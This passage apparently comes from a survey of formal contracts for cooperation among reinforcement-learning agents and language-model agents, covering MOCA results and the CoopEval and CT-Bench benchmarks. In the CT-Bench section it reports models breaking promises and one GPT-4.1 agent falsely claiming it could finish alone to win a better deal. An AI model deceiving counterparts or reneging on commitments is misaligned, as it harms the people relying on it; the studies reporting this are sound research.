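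Contracts that apply the same rule to everyone make such extreme cases less likely, but an agent that starts far from the apples could still lose from a contract the others like. A designer can keep most of the benefit for exploration by starting with $\nu = 2$ and raising it until every responder's vote counts. Restoring the unanimous vote only after training would be riskier, because a proposer that had learned to offer X would then always be refused.

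The partial vote also makes it harder to tell why MOCA works. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* suggests unreliable early estimates as one possible reason vanilla contracting struggles in complex games. But MOCA randomizes the contracts, freezes play and relaxes the vote, so comparing the two methods can't separate the effects of these changes. Running vanilla contracting with $\nu = 2$ would show how much the vote alone contributes.

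### Calculating the contract instead

The code released with the paper, the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes a second way to choose the contract. Instead of training a proposer, a solver takes the frozen value estimates and looks for the contract with the highest total value that all agents accept:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_i V_i(s_0, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(s_0, \theta) \geq V_i(s_0) \;\text{ for every agent } i$$

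This restores unanimous consent and avoids the noise of learning to propose, but it replaces the selfish proposer with a planner who maximizes welfare. In the earlier example where A pays B per square of river cleaned and can't charge for signing, the solver would choose the efficient rate of 1 instead of the 0.5 that A prefers. The solver's results therefore show the welfare that the contract space allows, which may be more than a selfish proposer would achieve.

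### Settings

These are the main settings in the experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each update to a network) | 0.0001 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Networks | two layers of 64 or of 256 units |
| Responders who decide in phase two ($\nu$) | 2 |
| Training, one-move games | 1 million steps |
| Training, other games | 10 million steps |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps in Cleanup and Harvest, up to 200 in Emergency Merge |

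The networks are small by current standards, but the agents in Cleanup and Harvest receive a short list of features, such as the position of the nearest apple, rather than an image. For the longer games, one figure caption gives 5 million training steps instead of 10 million, which would halve the number of proposals in phase two. A replication would ideally try both lengths.

Batch size matters more for learning to propose contracts than for learning to play, because each episode contains only one proposal. An example configuration from the Algorithmic Alignment Lab sets the batch at 64,000 steps per update, or 32,000 in Harvest. In Cleanup, 64,000 steps are a lot of data for learning to move around, but they cover only 64 episodes, so each update of the proposal policy would rest on 64 offers. A second phase of 1 million steps would allow about 16 such updates. Smaller batches or a longer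 second phase would give the proposer more chances to adjust.

The discount factor can also distort the choice of contract. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 300 steps of an episode account for 95% of the weight in a value computed from the start. A contract that preserves the orchard for the last 500 steps of Harvest would be valued barely higher than one that lets the agents strip it. If the designer cares about the total harvest, the proposer and responders should learn from the undiscounted reward of the whole episode.

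### Other ways to keep the proposer exploring

MOCA keeps the proposer from learning until play has settled. A less strict option is to let it learn slowly, as Tłuczek and colleagues do with their principal, which also uses PPO. They base this choice on results about learning at two speeds, where the fast learners have time to adapt to each small change by the slow one. Slow learning alone wasn't enough, since their purely selfish principal still ruined the system in the Coin Game.

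Another option is to give the proposer a short list of contracts and an incentive to retry those it has neglected. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a professor who knows whether a student is strong and a recruiter who decides whether to hire the student. The professor wants every student hired, while the recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. A contract sets how often the professor recommends each kind of student and what share of the recruiter's reward the professor receives. The professor chose from 108 such contracts.

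Both agents learned with discounted UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option. The bonus is larger for options with little recent evidence. Older results also count for less. With a discount of 0.95, a result's weight halves after about 14 further updates, so a contract that failed while the recruiter was inexperienced gets tried again.

In a version without payments, where a third of the students were strong, the method came close to the theoretical optimum, earning the professor 0.54 on average compared with 0.67. The best policy recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, which leaves the recruiter indifferent about hiring. The professor often recommended 45% of the weak students instead, which gives the recruiter a small incentive to follow the recommendation. Such a menu suits contracts with a few coarse terms, but the number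 of combinations grows quickly as the designer adds terms or finer steps.

### Signs of trouble

Agents that refuse every contract may be right to do so. To find out, the designer can freeze the agents' gameplay policies, run episodes under a range of contracts and compare each agent's reward with its reward under the null contract. If some contract benefits everyone and the agents refuse it, the problem lies in the voting, and a smaller $\nu$ or a sequential vote may help. If no contract benefits everyone, the designer can pick one that should work and train new agents under that contract alone. If the new agents do well, phase one was too short or covered too many contracts for the original agents to practice each one enough; otherwise, the problem may be the contract.

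A proposer that always makes the same offer may simply have found the best one. The same set of test episodes can be used to check whether another acceptable contract would give it more reward. Restarting phase two with a different initial offer provides another check. If the runs settle on contracts of clearly different value, the proposers haven't explored enough.

An offer might also work only with the agents that trained alongside the proposer. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests for this by freezing the principal and training new agents from scratch. In the Coin Game, the new agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states, and total reward stayed close to its level in training. The paper also holds one agent's policy fixed and divides the other's reward under its learned policy by its reward under the recommended policy. A ratio above 1 means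 that the agent has found a profitable deviation, but the average stayed near 1.

Noisy value estimates are harder to notice because they make results look too good. Suppose 100 contracts are equally valuable and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. A solver that chooses the contract with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by about 12.5 on average. Playing new episodes under the chosen contract and comparing their average reward with the estimate can reveal this error. If episode rewards have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 400 episodes has a standard error of 1.

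Small errors can also have large effects near a threshold. If B cleans only for more than 0.15 per piece, A does best by offering just above 0.15, and an offer of 0.14 gets no cleaning. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes small extra payments, called nudging, to keep offers above such thresholds. Without nudging, the learned principal came within 1% to 2% of the best possible result in randomly generated games with two choices at each step. In the Coin Game on a small grid, however, it needed a form of nudging to do well.

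### When vanilla contracting is enough

Vanilla contracting works well when agents learn to respond to a contract before the proposer narrows its offers. In the experiments, it was enough for the one-move games and Emergency Merge, while MOCA helped most in Cleanup and Harvest.

In Public Goods, the vanilla proposer's early focus on promising contracts can even help. With eight agents, only 29% of uniformly drawn rates are high enough to make full investment worthwhile, so MOCA would train for most of phase one on contracts under which the agents learn to invest nothing. A vanilla proposer can concentrate on the better rates as soon as some agents respond to them.

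Before choosing a method for a new game, a designer can fix one promising contract and count the episodes that agents need to learn to play well under it. The designer can then run vanilla contracting briefly and track the spread of the proposer's offers. If the agents need 200 episodes and the spread takes 2,000 to halve, vanilla contracting will probably work. If the spread halves in 200 episodes but the agents need 2,000, the proposer will settle on its offers before the agents play well enough for their returns to reflect the contract's value.

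## Results in Cleanup, Harvest and simpler games

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* compares vanilla contracting and MOCA with gifting, separate training and joint training. In separate training, each agent learns from its own reward in the original game. In joint training, a single controller picks all the agents' actions and learns from their total reward. In the 2023 version, the comparison covers five games, each with 2, 4 and 8 agents. Every combination of game, group size and method has five runs, for a total of 375.

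The main results are learning curves and bar charts of total reward, so for most games they show how the methods rank but give no exact figures. The journal version by Haupt and colleagues again tests one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

### Simplified versions of Cleanup and Harvest

To save computation, the experiments replace the usual images with a short list of features. In Cleanup, an agent receives about a dozen numbers: its own position and orientation, those of the nearest other agent, the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest piece of waste, and the number of apples and pieces of waste on the map. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard version, in which an agent receives a colour image of 15 by 15 squares, or 675 numbers, and first has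 to learn what apples and waste look like.

The short list also always includes the amount of waste, which the image often leaves out because an agent deep in the orchard can't see the river in a window of that size. But with eight agents, each agent knows the position of only one of the other seven. The agents therefore don't see the full state, although Theorem 3.1 requires them to.

Harvest has no punishment beam, so agents can't save the apples by removing their rivals, a strategy *Gossip Agents* describes. They have to eat fewer apples instead. The lack of a beam also makes the designer's job easier, because a fine for eating apples in sparse patches wouldn't prevent agents from zapping others who haven't defected, which Demir and colleagues count as a form of defection.

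### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting reached the best possible total for all three group sizes, by the paper's account, while separate training and gifting ended at the poor equilibrium. The rules of the game give the totals for these outcomes:

| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One agent cooperates | 3 | 15 | 63 |
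| Everyone cooperates | 4 | 16 | 64 |

With eight agents, the best outcome is worth eight times as much as mutual defection, so contracting clearly made a large difference. But 63 and 64 are hard to tell apart on a bar chart. One cooperator and seven defectors also form an equilibrium under the largest fine in the contract space, so a bar near the top doesn't prove that all eight agents cooperated.

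Contracting sometimes did better than joint training, even though a single controller could in principle choose the best outcome directly. The paper suggests that the controller has too many combinations of actions to search. Eight agents with two actions each have 256 joint actions, while a single agent under a contract chooses between two.

The payoffs may be a bigger obstacle. When $k$ of the eight agents cooperate, for $k$ from 1 to 7, the total is $9(8-k)$. A controller that starts with four cooperators gets 36, and it gains 9 each time it switches one of them to defecting, until one cooperator is left and the total is 63. Adding a second cooperator would then lower the total to 54. The total is 64 when all eight cooperate, but to get there without first lowering the total, the controller would have to switch all seven defectors at once. A method that improves its policy in small steps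 could easily stop at 63.

The paper covers the Stag Hunt in an appendix. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes for hare always gets 2, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, so the agents need a contract only to coordinate on it. Without a contract, hunting stag is better for an agent only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hunt stag too. If a contract makes an agent that hunts hare pay the other more than 2, hunting stag is better whatever the other does.

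The good outcome in the Stag Hunt is already an equilibrium, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the Stag Hunt is a weaker test of contracts. It is a fairer test of gifting, because gifts can guide learners towards that equilibrium.

### Public Goods

In Public Goods, joint training did better than MOCA, especially in larger groups, but it didn't beat vanilla contracting. The total reward is 0 if nobody invests. If everyone invests fully, it is 0.4 with two agents, 0.8 with four and 1.6 with eight.

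The controller only has to learn to invest everything here, because each unit that any agent invests raises the total by 0.2, regardless of what the others do. MOCA's agents have to learn a different response for each contract. With eight agents, they should invest nothing at a rate of 0.8 and everything at 0.9, where they gain only 0.05 for each unit. A network that has only partly learned this jump will invest an intermediate amount at rates near the threshold. If all eight agents invest half, the total is 0.8 instead of 1.6.

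The proposer could avoid these rates by offering 1.2, where investing a unit gains 0.35. It loses nothing by choosing a higher rate, because nobody pays the fine if everyone invests. But MOCA freezes the agents' play before the proposer settles on an offer, so agents that still invest only 90% at the chosen rate can't improve further. Vanilla agents, by contrast, keep learning under the contracts the proposer actually offers.

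The paper instead credits the vanilla proposer's early focus on promising contracts, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of freezing play.

### Emergency Merge

In Emergency Merge, an ambulance approaches a merge behind one, three or seven cars. It loses 100 per step until it reaches the end of the road segment past the merge, while each car loses 1 per step. The cars can go at most a quarter as fast as the ambulance. The agents control only their acceleration, since built-in controllers handle the merging and stop cars before they hit one another. An episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if there is a crash.

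With eight agents, the ambulance can lose up to 20,000 in an episode and the seven cars together up to 1,400. The total reward therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the ambulance gets through.

Under the contract, cars behind the ambulance when it merges receive a payment for each unit of distance from it, and cars ahead pay at the same rate. At a rate of 10, a car half a unit behind receives 5, and a car half a unit ahead pays 5. Dropping from half a unit ahead to half a unit behind therefore gains the car 10, which makes up for a delay of up to ten steps.

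Vanilla contracting, MOCA and joint training performed about equally well, and the two contracting methods did much better than separate training. The paper attributes this to the game's simplicity. Each agent chooses only its acceleration, and a car can respond to the contract by slowing down.

### Cleanup

Contracting ran into difficulty in Cleanup, where the size of the group mattered. Vanilla contracting fell behind with four and eight agents. MOCA did at least as well as joint training for every group size, and it did better than separate training and gifting. (One sentence in the paper lists Cleanup among the games where vanilla contracting is sufficient, but the figure caption and the rest of the text contradict it for the larger groups.)

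The unreliable early estimates mentioned earlier may be one reason. Another possible reason is that agents in Cleanup negotiate much less often, because they vote once per episode and an episode takes 1,000 steps instead of one. If each of eight agents accepts half the time and all of them must accept, they sign one contract in 256. At the training lengths in the figure caption, this gives:

| Game | Steps of training | Episodes | Contracts signed by eight agents |
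|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Public Goods | 1 million | 1 million | about 3,900 |
| Emergency Merge | 5 million | at least 25,000 | at least 98 |
| Cleanup, Harvest | 5 million | 5,000 | about 20 |

These figures assume that the agents keep accepting contracts half the time, which they wouldn't do as they learned. Still, vanilla contracting works in the games where agents get the most practice at negotiating. Larger groups also get less practice. By the same calculation, two agents in Cleanup would sign 1,250 contracts, and four would sign about 310.

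MOCA's first phase avoids this problem because it imposes a contract in every episode without a vote. A designer could give vanilla contracting the same advantage by making acceptance automatic early in training. If that matched MOCA's results, the random contracts would be unnecessary.

### Harvest

In Harvest, too, MOCA matched or beat joint training with four and eight agents, while vanilla contracting did worse. With two agents, however, separate training did best. According to the paper, the map is so wide that two agents hardly ever meet. Each can treat the apples around it as its own, and has good reason not to strip a patch it expects to harvest again. Two-agent Harvest is therefore barely a dilemma, so a contract can improve little.

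This explains why separate training did well but not why contracting did worse. Because the proposer can always offer the null contract and the responder can always refuse, agents that negotiated perfectly would get at least what they get without a contract, so the shortfall must come from learning.

MOCA's first phase could easily cause such a shortfall. The program draws fines between 0 and 10, and nine out of ten exceed the value of an apple, which is 1. With 5 million steps, the first phase has 4,500 episodes, and the fine is below 0.1 in only about 45 of them. Agents in separate training spend all 5,000 episodes learning the ordinary game. MOCA's agents may play it worse, in which case even a proposer who offers no fine can't recover the difference.

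The result gives designers an idea of how much is lost by adding contracts to a game with no dilemma to solve. Before adding contracts to a new game, it makes sense to check how much agents lose by training separately.

### Joint training as a yardstick

MOCA often beat joint training by a wide margin in the longer games. No method can beat the best joint policy, so joint training must have fallen well short of it in those cases.

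The paper's explanation is more convincing here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each agent has eight actions, two agents have 64 joint actions, four have 4,096 and eight have almost 17 million. The controller also learns from a single total reward, so it is hard to tell whose action helped. Wei and colleagues mention the related "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, another may learn to do nothing, because its exploration mostly disturbs the first agent and lowers the total reward.

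Contracts make the task easier because an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup gets paid at once, while the controller has to connect the cleaning with apples that grow later and that other agents eat. Part of MOCA's advantage over joint training may come from this more immediate feedback. A controller given the same extra reward for cleaning during training might catch up.

Nobody therefore knows how close MOCA came to the optimum in Cleanup or Harvest. The best possible total is at least as high as MOCA's score, since a controller could copy what MOCA's agents do, but it could be much higher. Hand-written policies would be a better benchmark. In Cleanup, for example, a designer could assign a fixed number of agents to the river and try every number to find which brings in the most apples.

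### How reliable the comparison is

Five runs per method are few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary a lot with the random starting point. The error bars show one standard deviation across the runs. If two methods have the same standard deviation, their averages must differ by about one and a half standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Large differences, such as those in the eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, easily meet this threshold. Where one method is only slightly ahead, the ranking could change with another five runs.

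The length of training is also uncertain. Besides the conflicting figures of 10 million and 5 million steps, an example configuration in the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's code uses 15 million. This could affect the comparison with joint training most, because a slow learner might catch up with more steps. The learning curves would normally help here, but they leave out MOCA because its agents practise under random contracts for most of training and their reward at that stage isn't comparable.

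More importantly, the experiments never test a contract imposed by the designer. In Harvest, a fixed fine for eating apples in sparse patches might save the apples just as well without any negotiation. The experiments show that agents do well when they can negotiate over a well-chosen payment, but not how much the negotiation contributes. Testing imposed contracts would take little extra compute, because MOCA's first phase already trains agents under the whole range of contracts. The designer would only have to freeze the agents' policies and record the total reward under each contract.

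The results also cover only total reward, while the case for voluntary contracts depends on each responder doing at least as well as it would without one. MOCA's partial vote can bind an agent to a contract it would have refused. Reporting each agent's reward alongside what it would get if the contract were rejected would show whether this happened.

These experiments don't test Theorem 3.1 directly, because the agents see only part of the state, can't make signing payments and choose from contracts defined by a single number. Bad results, such as those in two-agent Harvest, therefore don't count against the theorem, while the good results suggest that contracting can work without its assumptions, at least in these games.

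The paper uses hand-designed contracts and describes hand design as the main obstacle to using contracts in more realistic settings. It suggests that agents could learn which features of a state a contract should depend on. In his thesis, Christoffersen also leaves groups of more than eight agents to future work.

### Later work on the same games

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments by December 2026. The public code includes configurations for 2, 4 and 8 agents in Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge. It also includes versions of Cleanup and Harvest with image observations, so testing whether the results depend on the short list of features would be fairly easy. Few people seem to have used the code. One index of the repository listed eight stars, two forks and no reported issues.

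Researchers still use Cleanup and Harvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls them standard benchmarks and uses the Melting Pot versions, which have seven agents each. Cleanup is also a dilemma for people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed one unit more than their group's average collected about one apple fewer than the average. But when a group's average contribution was one unit higher, its members collected 3.7 more apples on average.

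The recent alternatives to contracts mostly change what agents want. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave PPO agents a concern for others without letting them observe the others' rewards. Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies the model to another agent $j$:

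$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

Agent $i$ estimates what it would have earned in agent $j$'s place. In one version of the method, $i$ keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent and adds a term to its own reward that depends on these totals. An agent averse to inequality, for example, loses reward when it is ahead of the others or behind them.

In the Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest, the best version of the method achieved a higher total reward than ordinary PPO. In Cleanup, agents with inequality aversion produced more when they used their own estimates of the others' rewards than when they used the true rewards, and the poorest agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, using the true rewards led to the highest total, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

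Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. They therefore also report the lowest reward any agent received, which would be just as informative for contracts. Their method needs agents to observe what the others see and do during training, and it works best when all agents value the same things. MOCA only requires each agent to learn what a contract is worth to itself, so selfish agents with different goals can use it.

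Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that methods often depend on the size of the payoffs, even when the dilemma stays the same. In a two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, learned incentives produced high cooperation at first but did worse when all payoffs were rescaled. Inequality aversion failed both before and after the rescaling.

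Their own method, DRIVE, calculates payments from the differences between agents' rewards. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected reports its reward to the others. Each of them subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds that difference to its reward, and the agent that sent it subtracts the same amount from its own.

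In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, suppose one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. The defector sends 0, and the cooperator sends back its average, -3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with -3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the other agent does. If all payoffs were ten times as large, the transfer would grow from 3 to 30 and cooperating would still be better.

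A formal contract doesn't adjust in this way. With payoffs ten times as large, an agent gains 10 by defecting, so a fine of 1.5 no longer deters it. The proposer can't raise the fine enough to deter it, because the contract space for two agents only allows fines up to 2. Adding the same amount to every payoff does no harm, because the gain from defecting stays the same. A designer who expects rewards to change in scale could define fines as a multiple of some typical reward, such as the average over recent episodes.

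However, the defector in the example would do better to send nothing, so DRIVE relies on agents to follow the protocol and report their rewards honestly. Formal contracts avoid this weakness because the program that enforces them only needs to observe states and actions.

Other work suggests testing contracts among agents that differ more from one another. In the existing experiments, only Emergency Merge gives agents different roles from the start. Demir and colleagues study Harvest with ten agents, five of whom get different rewards for apples or have a wider beam. A single fine can still work if apples are worth more to some agents than to others. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to half the agents and 2 to the rest, and eating one from a sparse patch reduces the other agents' later rewards by 1.5 in total. With a fine of 1.5, the first group leaves such apples alone and the second group eats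 them, which maximizes total reward. But the agents would disagree about the fine, because those in the first group would rarely pay it and would often receive a share. They would therefore gain more from the contract than those in the second group, who might refuse to sign without a payment.

Language models, whose abilities are far more general, also struggle in these games. *OpenSocialJax* tests current models in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and none fully resolves either dilemma. In the Harvest version, the GPT and open-source models stripped the orchard early in every trial and didn't improve with experience. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than a simple greedy strategy.

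## Contracts between language-model agents

The reinforcement learners in the previous section needed thousands of episodes to learn what a contract was worth, and they could choose only the size of a payment that the designer had already defined. A language model can read the rules of a game it has never played and propose a contract of its own in its first message, which removes much of the exploration problem that MOCA addresses. But the agents have to predict from a description how everyone will act under a contract they have never tried. The system also needs a way to convert the contract's wording into payments.

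Language-model agents also differ from reinforcement learners in the source of their goals. Training makes a reinforcement learner maximize reward, whereas a language model tries to collect points because it is prompted to. The language model may have other inclinations, such as the tendency to keep unenforced agreements that Huang and colleagues observed.

### Bargaining in Minecraft

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen et al., 2023) applies formal contracts to language models that play Minecraft. It adapts Voyager, an agent that plays by repeatedly prompting a language model, so that agents first negotiate a contract in natural language and a judge then assesses their play under it.

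In a game called Double-Vein, two agents mine iron and diamonds. Each ore is worth different amounts to the two agents, and only one agent has a pickaxe that can mine diamonds. In one negotiation, the agents Gizmo and Glitch agreed at once that Gizmo would mine 12 pieces of iron, worth 4 emeralds each to it, and Glitch would mine 6 diamonds, worth 5 each. They haggled only over how much Gizmo should pay Glitch:

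| Offer | Payment | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second, which Gizmo accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch asked for 14, thinking this would leave them equal, but it had forgotten to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total. Gizmo noticed the imbalance and offered 9, which does make them equal. Glitch then argued that diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepted 11. Both agents aimed for a roughly even split, and neither mentioned what it would earn without a contract, although that figure determines the division in Theorem 3.1.

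A second game is modeled on Cleanup, with giant mushrooms that regrow only while the river holds fewer than seven blocks of slime. The agents did best under a contract that gave each agent a fixed role. A contract that made them regularly swap roles produced less, but still more than play without a contract. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and they compare contracts only with play without a contract.

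### Contracts against three alternatives

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of one-shot games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points. There were four main games:

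- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection;
- the Public Goods game, here with three players and contributions multiplied by 1.5 instead of 1.2;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other;
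- a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The models played each game without any mechanism and then with each of these:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
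- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see each new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** a player can let a mediator act for it. The mediator follows a public plan that depends on how many players delegate, such as cooperating if both do and defecting if only one does.
- **Contract:** the players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

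The agents wrote the contracts themselves, in four steps:

1. Each agent drafts a contract that assigns a whole number to every action. An agent that takes the action receives that many points from the others, or pays them if the number is negative.
2. The agents read all the drafts and approve as many as they like. The draft with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning draft, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
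4. They play the game with the payments added.

A short calculation shows how hard each game is to fix this way. As with the earlier fines, what matters is how much more the contract pays an agent for cooperating than for any other action. That difference has to be at least:

| Game | For cooperation to be a best response when the others cooperate | For cooperation to be a best response whatever the others do |
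|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 1 | 3 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 10 |

The drafts made cooperation weakly dominant (never worse than another action, and sometimes better) 94% of the time in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, where a payment can look generous but still be too small, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time, and Claude succeeded 83% of the time.

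The next table shows the average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
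| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts worked best in three of the four games. In the Trust Game, repetition yielded 9.3 points per player, compared with 8.7 under contracts.

Contracts' lead over mediation came from the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, and once users had switched away from them, the two mechanisms did equally well. Contracts are easier for weak models to use because one agent's good draft can serve the whole group, and each agent can then see that cooperating is its best choice without predicting what the others will do. Even so, GPT-4o averaged only 0.45 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

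Tewolde and colleagues ran the Stag Hunt as a check, and contracts did worst among the mechanisms. Players averaged 4.3 out of 5 points with contracts, at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms, and 3.7 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B got about 3.5 each, so negotiating payments seems to have helped them little in a game where they only had to coordinate.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem weaker than Theorem 3.1. If some outcome of a one-shot game is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria, contracts can support that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the proof, each player that complies collects a large sum from each of the others, and these payments cancel when everyone complies. But there is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players refuse every contract and defect.

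The models mostly avoided the deadlock that simultaneous voting allows. In all but two combinations of game and mechanism, at least one draft won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often. The models thus behaved like voters who never cast a weakly dominated vote.

### Trading on a board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that agents have to plan around over many moves, whereas in a one-shot game an agent signs and then acts once. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, cross a 4-by-4 board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corner tiles.

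A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores 0. The shortest route takes six moves. If both players take a six-move route, they have 20 chips left between them and score 140 in total.

The 80 boards fall into three groups. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

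In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's moves, since they can't swap chips directly, and decide whether to keep each promise when the move comes. Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, each playing against a copy of itself. The prompts told the models to be selfish and gave them the best route for each player. On average, the models broke 32% of their promises, but the rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

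Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three types of contract, depending on the experiment:

- **Coded contract:** the players agree on which tiles they will pay for. A judge model turns this into a structured list, both players confirm it, and a program transfers the chips. A player that can't pay when its turn comes scores 0.
- **Natural-language contract:** the players negotiate over tiles in the same way, but nobody writes a list. At each move, the judge model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the chip moves automatically.
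- **Shared points:** each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. The program transfers the points at the end, but the players' promises to pay for moves remain unenforced.

These are the averages over the six models. The last column gives the share of asymmetric boards on which both players scored more than they could have without interacting.

| | Share of the maximum total score | Both players finish | Both gain |
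|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Shared points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Coded contract | 89% | 79% | 6% |

Coded contracts clearly raised the total score. Their advantage was smaller in a version where players could exchange chips on the spot (84% with a coded contract and 81% without a contract). This fits the theory, since an immediate swap leaves fewer promises to enforce.

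Enforcement mattered most when one player was unreliable. On mutually dependent boards without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 3 as Blue against Qwen3-30B, which averaged 52. GPT-4.1 paid for Qwen3-30B's moves, and Qwen3-30B reached the goal but kept only 6% of its own promises. With a coded contract, both the exploited model and the exploiter did better, with GPT-4.1 averaging 49 and Qwen3-30B 65.

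Wyse and colleagues ran each board only once per model and contract type, except with GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the error rates are probably out of date.

### Why natural language did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 79% of the time with a coded contract, 61% with none and 46% with a natural-language contract. The two types of contract were about equally good as agreements, each covering about 2.6 tiles per game. The players needed four tiles between them, so they usually had to make further deals during play to finish.

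With natural-language contracts, the models proposed 1.4 of these deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. When a player declined to trade, it cited the existing contract in its reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on an agreement that didn't cover everything they needed.

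The judge seems to have caused few of the failures. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among 1,155 moves that it approved. Each error involved a tile near one in the contract. But this check did not cover moves that the judge wrongly refused.

The experiment's coded contracts also come with a list of tiles that both players see and confirm, which makes a missing tile easier to spot. Natural-language contracts might do better with the same kind of summary, so the result doesn't show that contracts have to be in code.

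Negotiating in words also lets agents make false claims. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on a mutually dependent board, Blue insisted that it could finish alone by a longer route. No such route existed, but Red agreed that Blue didn't need its help and added a green chip to its offer. Under Theorem 3.1, agents know one another's rejection values. Here neither player worked out that Blue would score 0 without a deal, though both had the information to do so.

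### Who gained on asymmetric boards

Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, which earns it 70, and Blue needs one red chip. If Red spends a chip on that move for Blue, Red drops to 65 and Blue rises from 0 to 75, so Red needs more than 5 points in return. Red could ask Blue to spend chips on two of Red's moves across blue tiles, which would leave Red with 75 and Blue with 65. But Red would have to find a new route to benefit, since the one it can take alone crosses no blue tiles.

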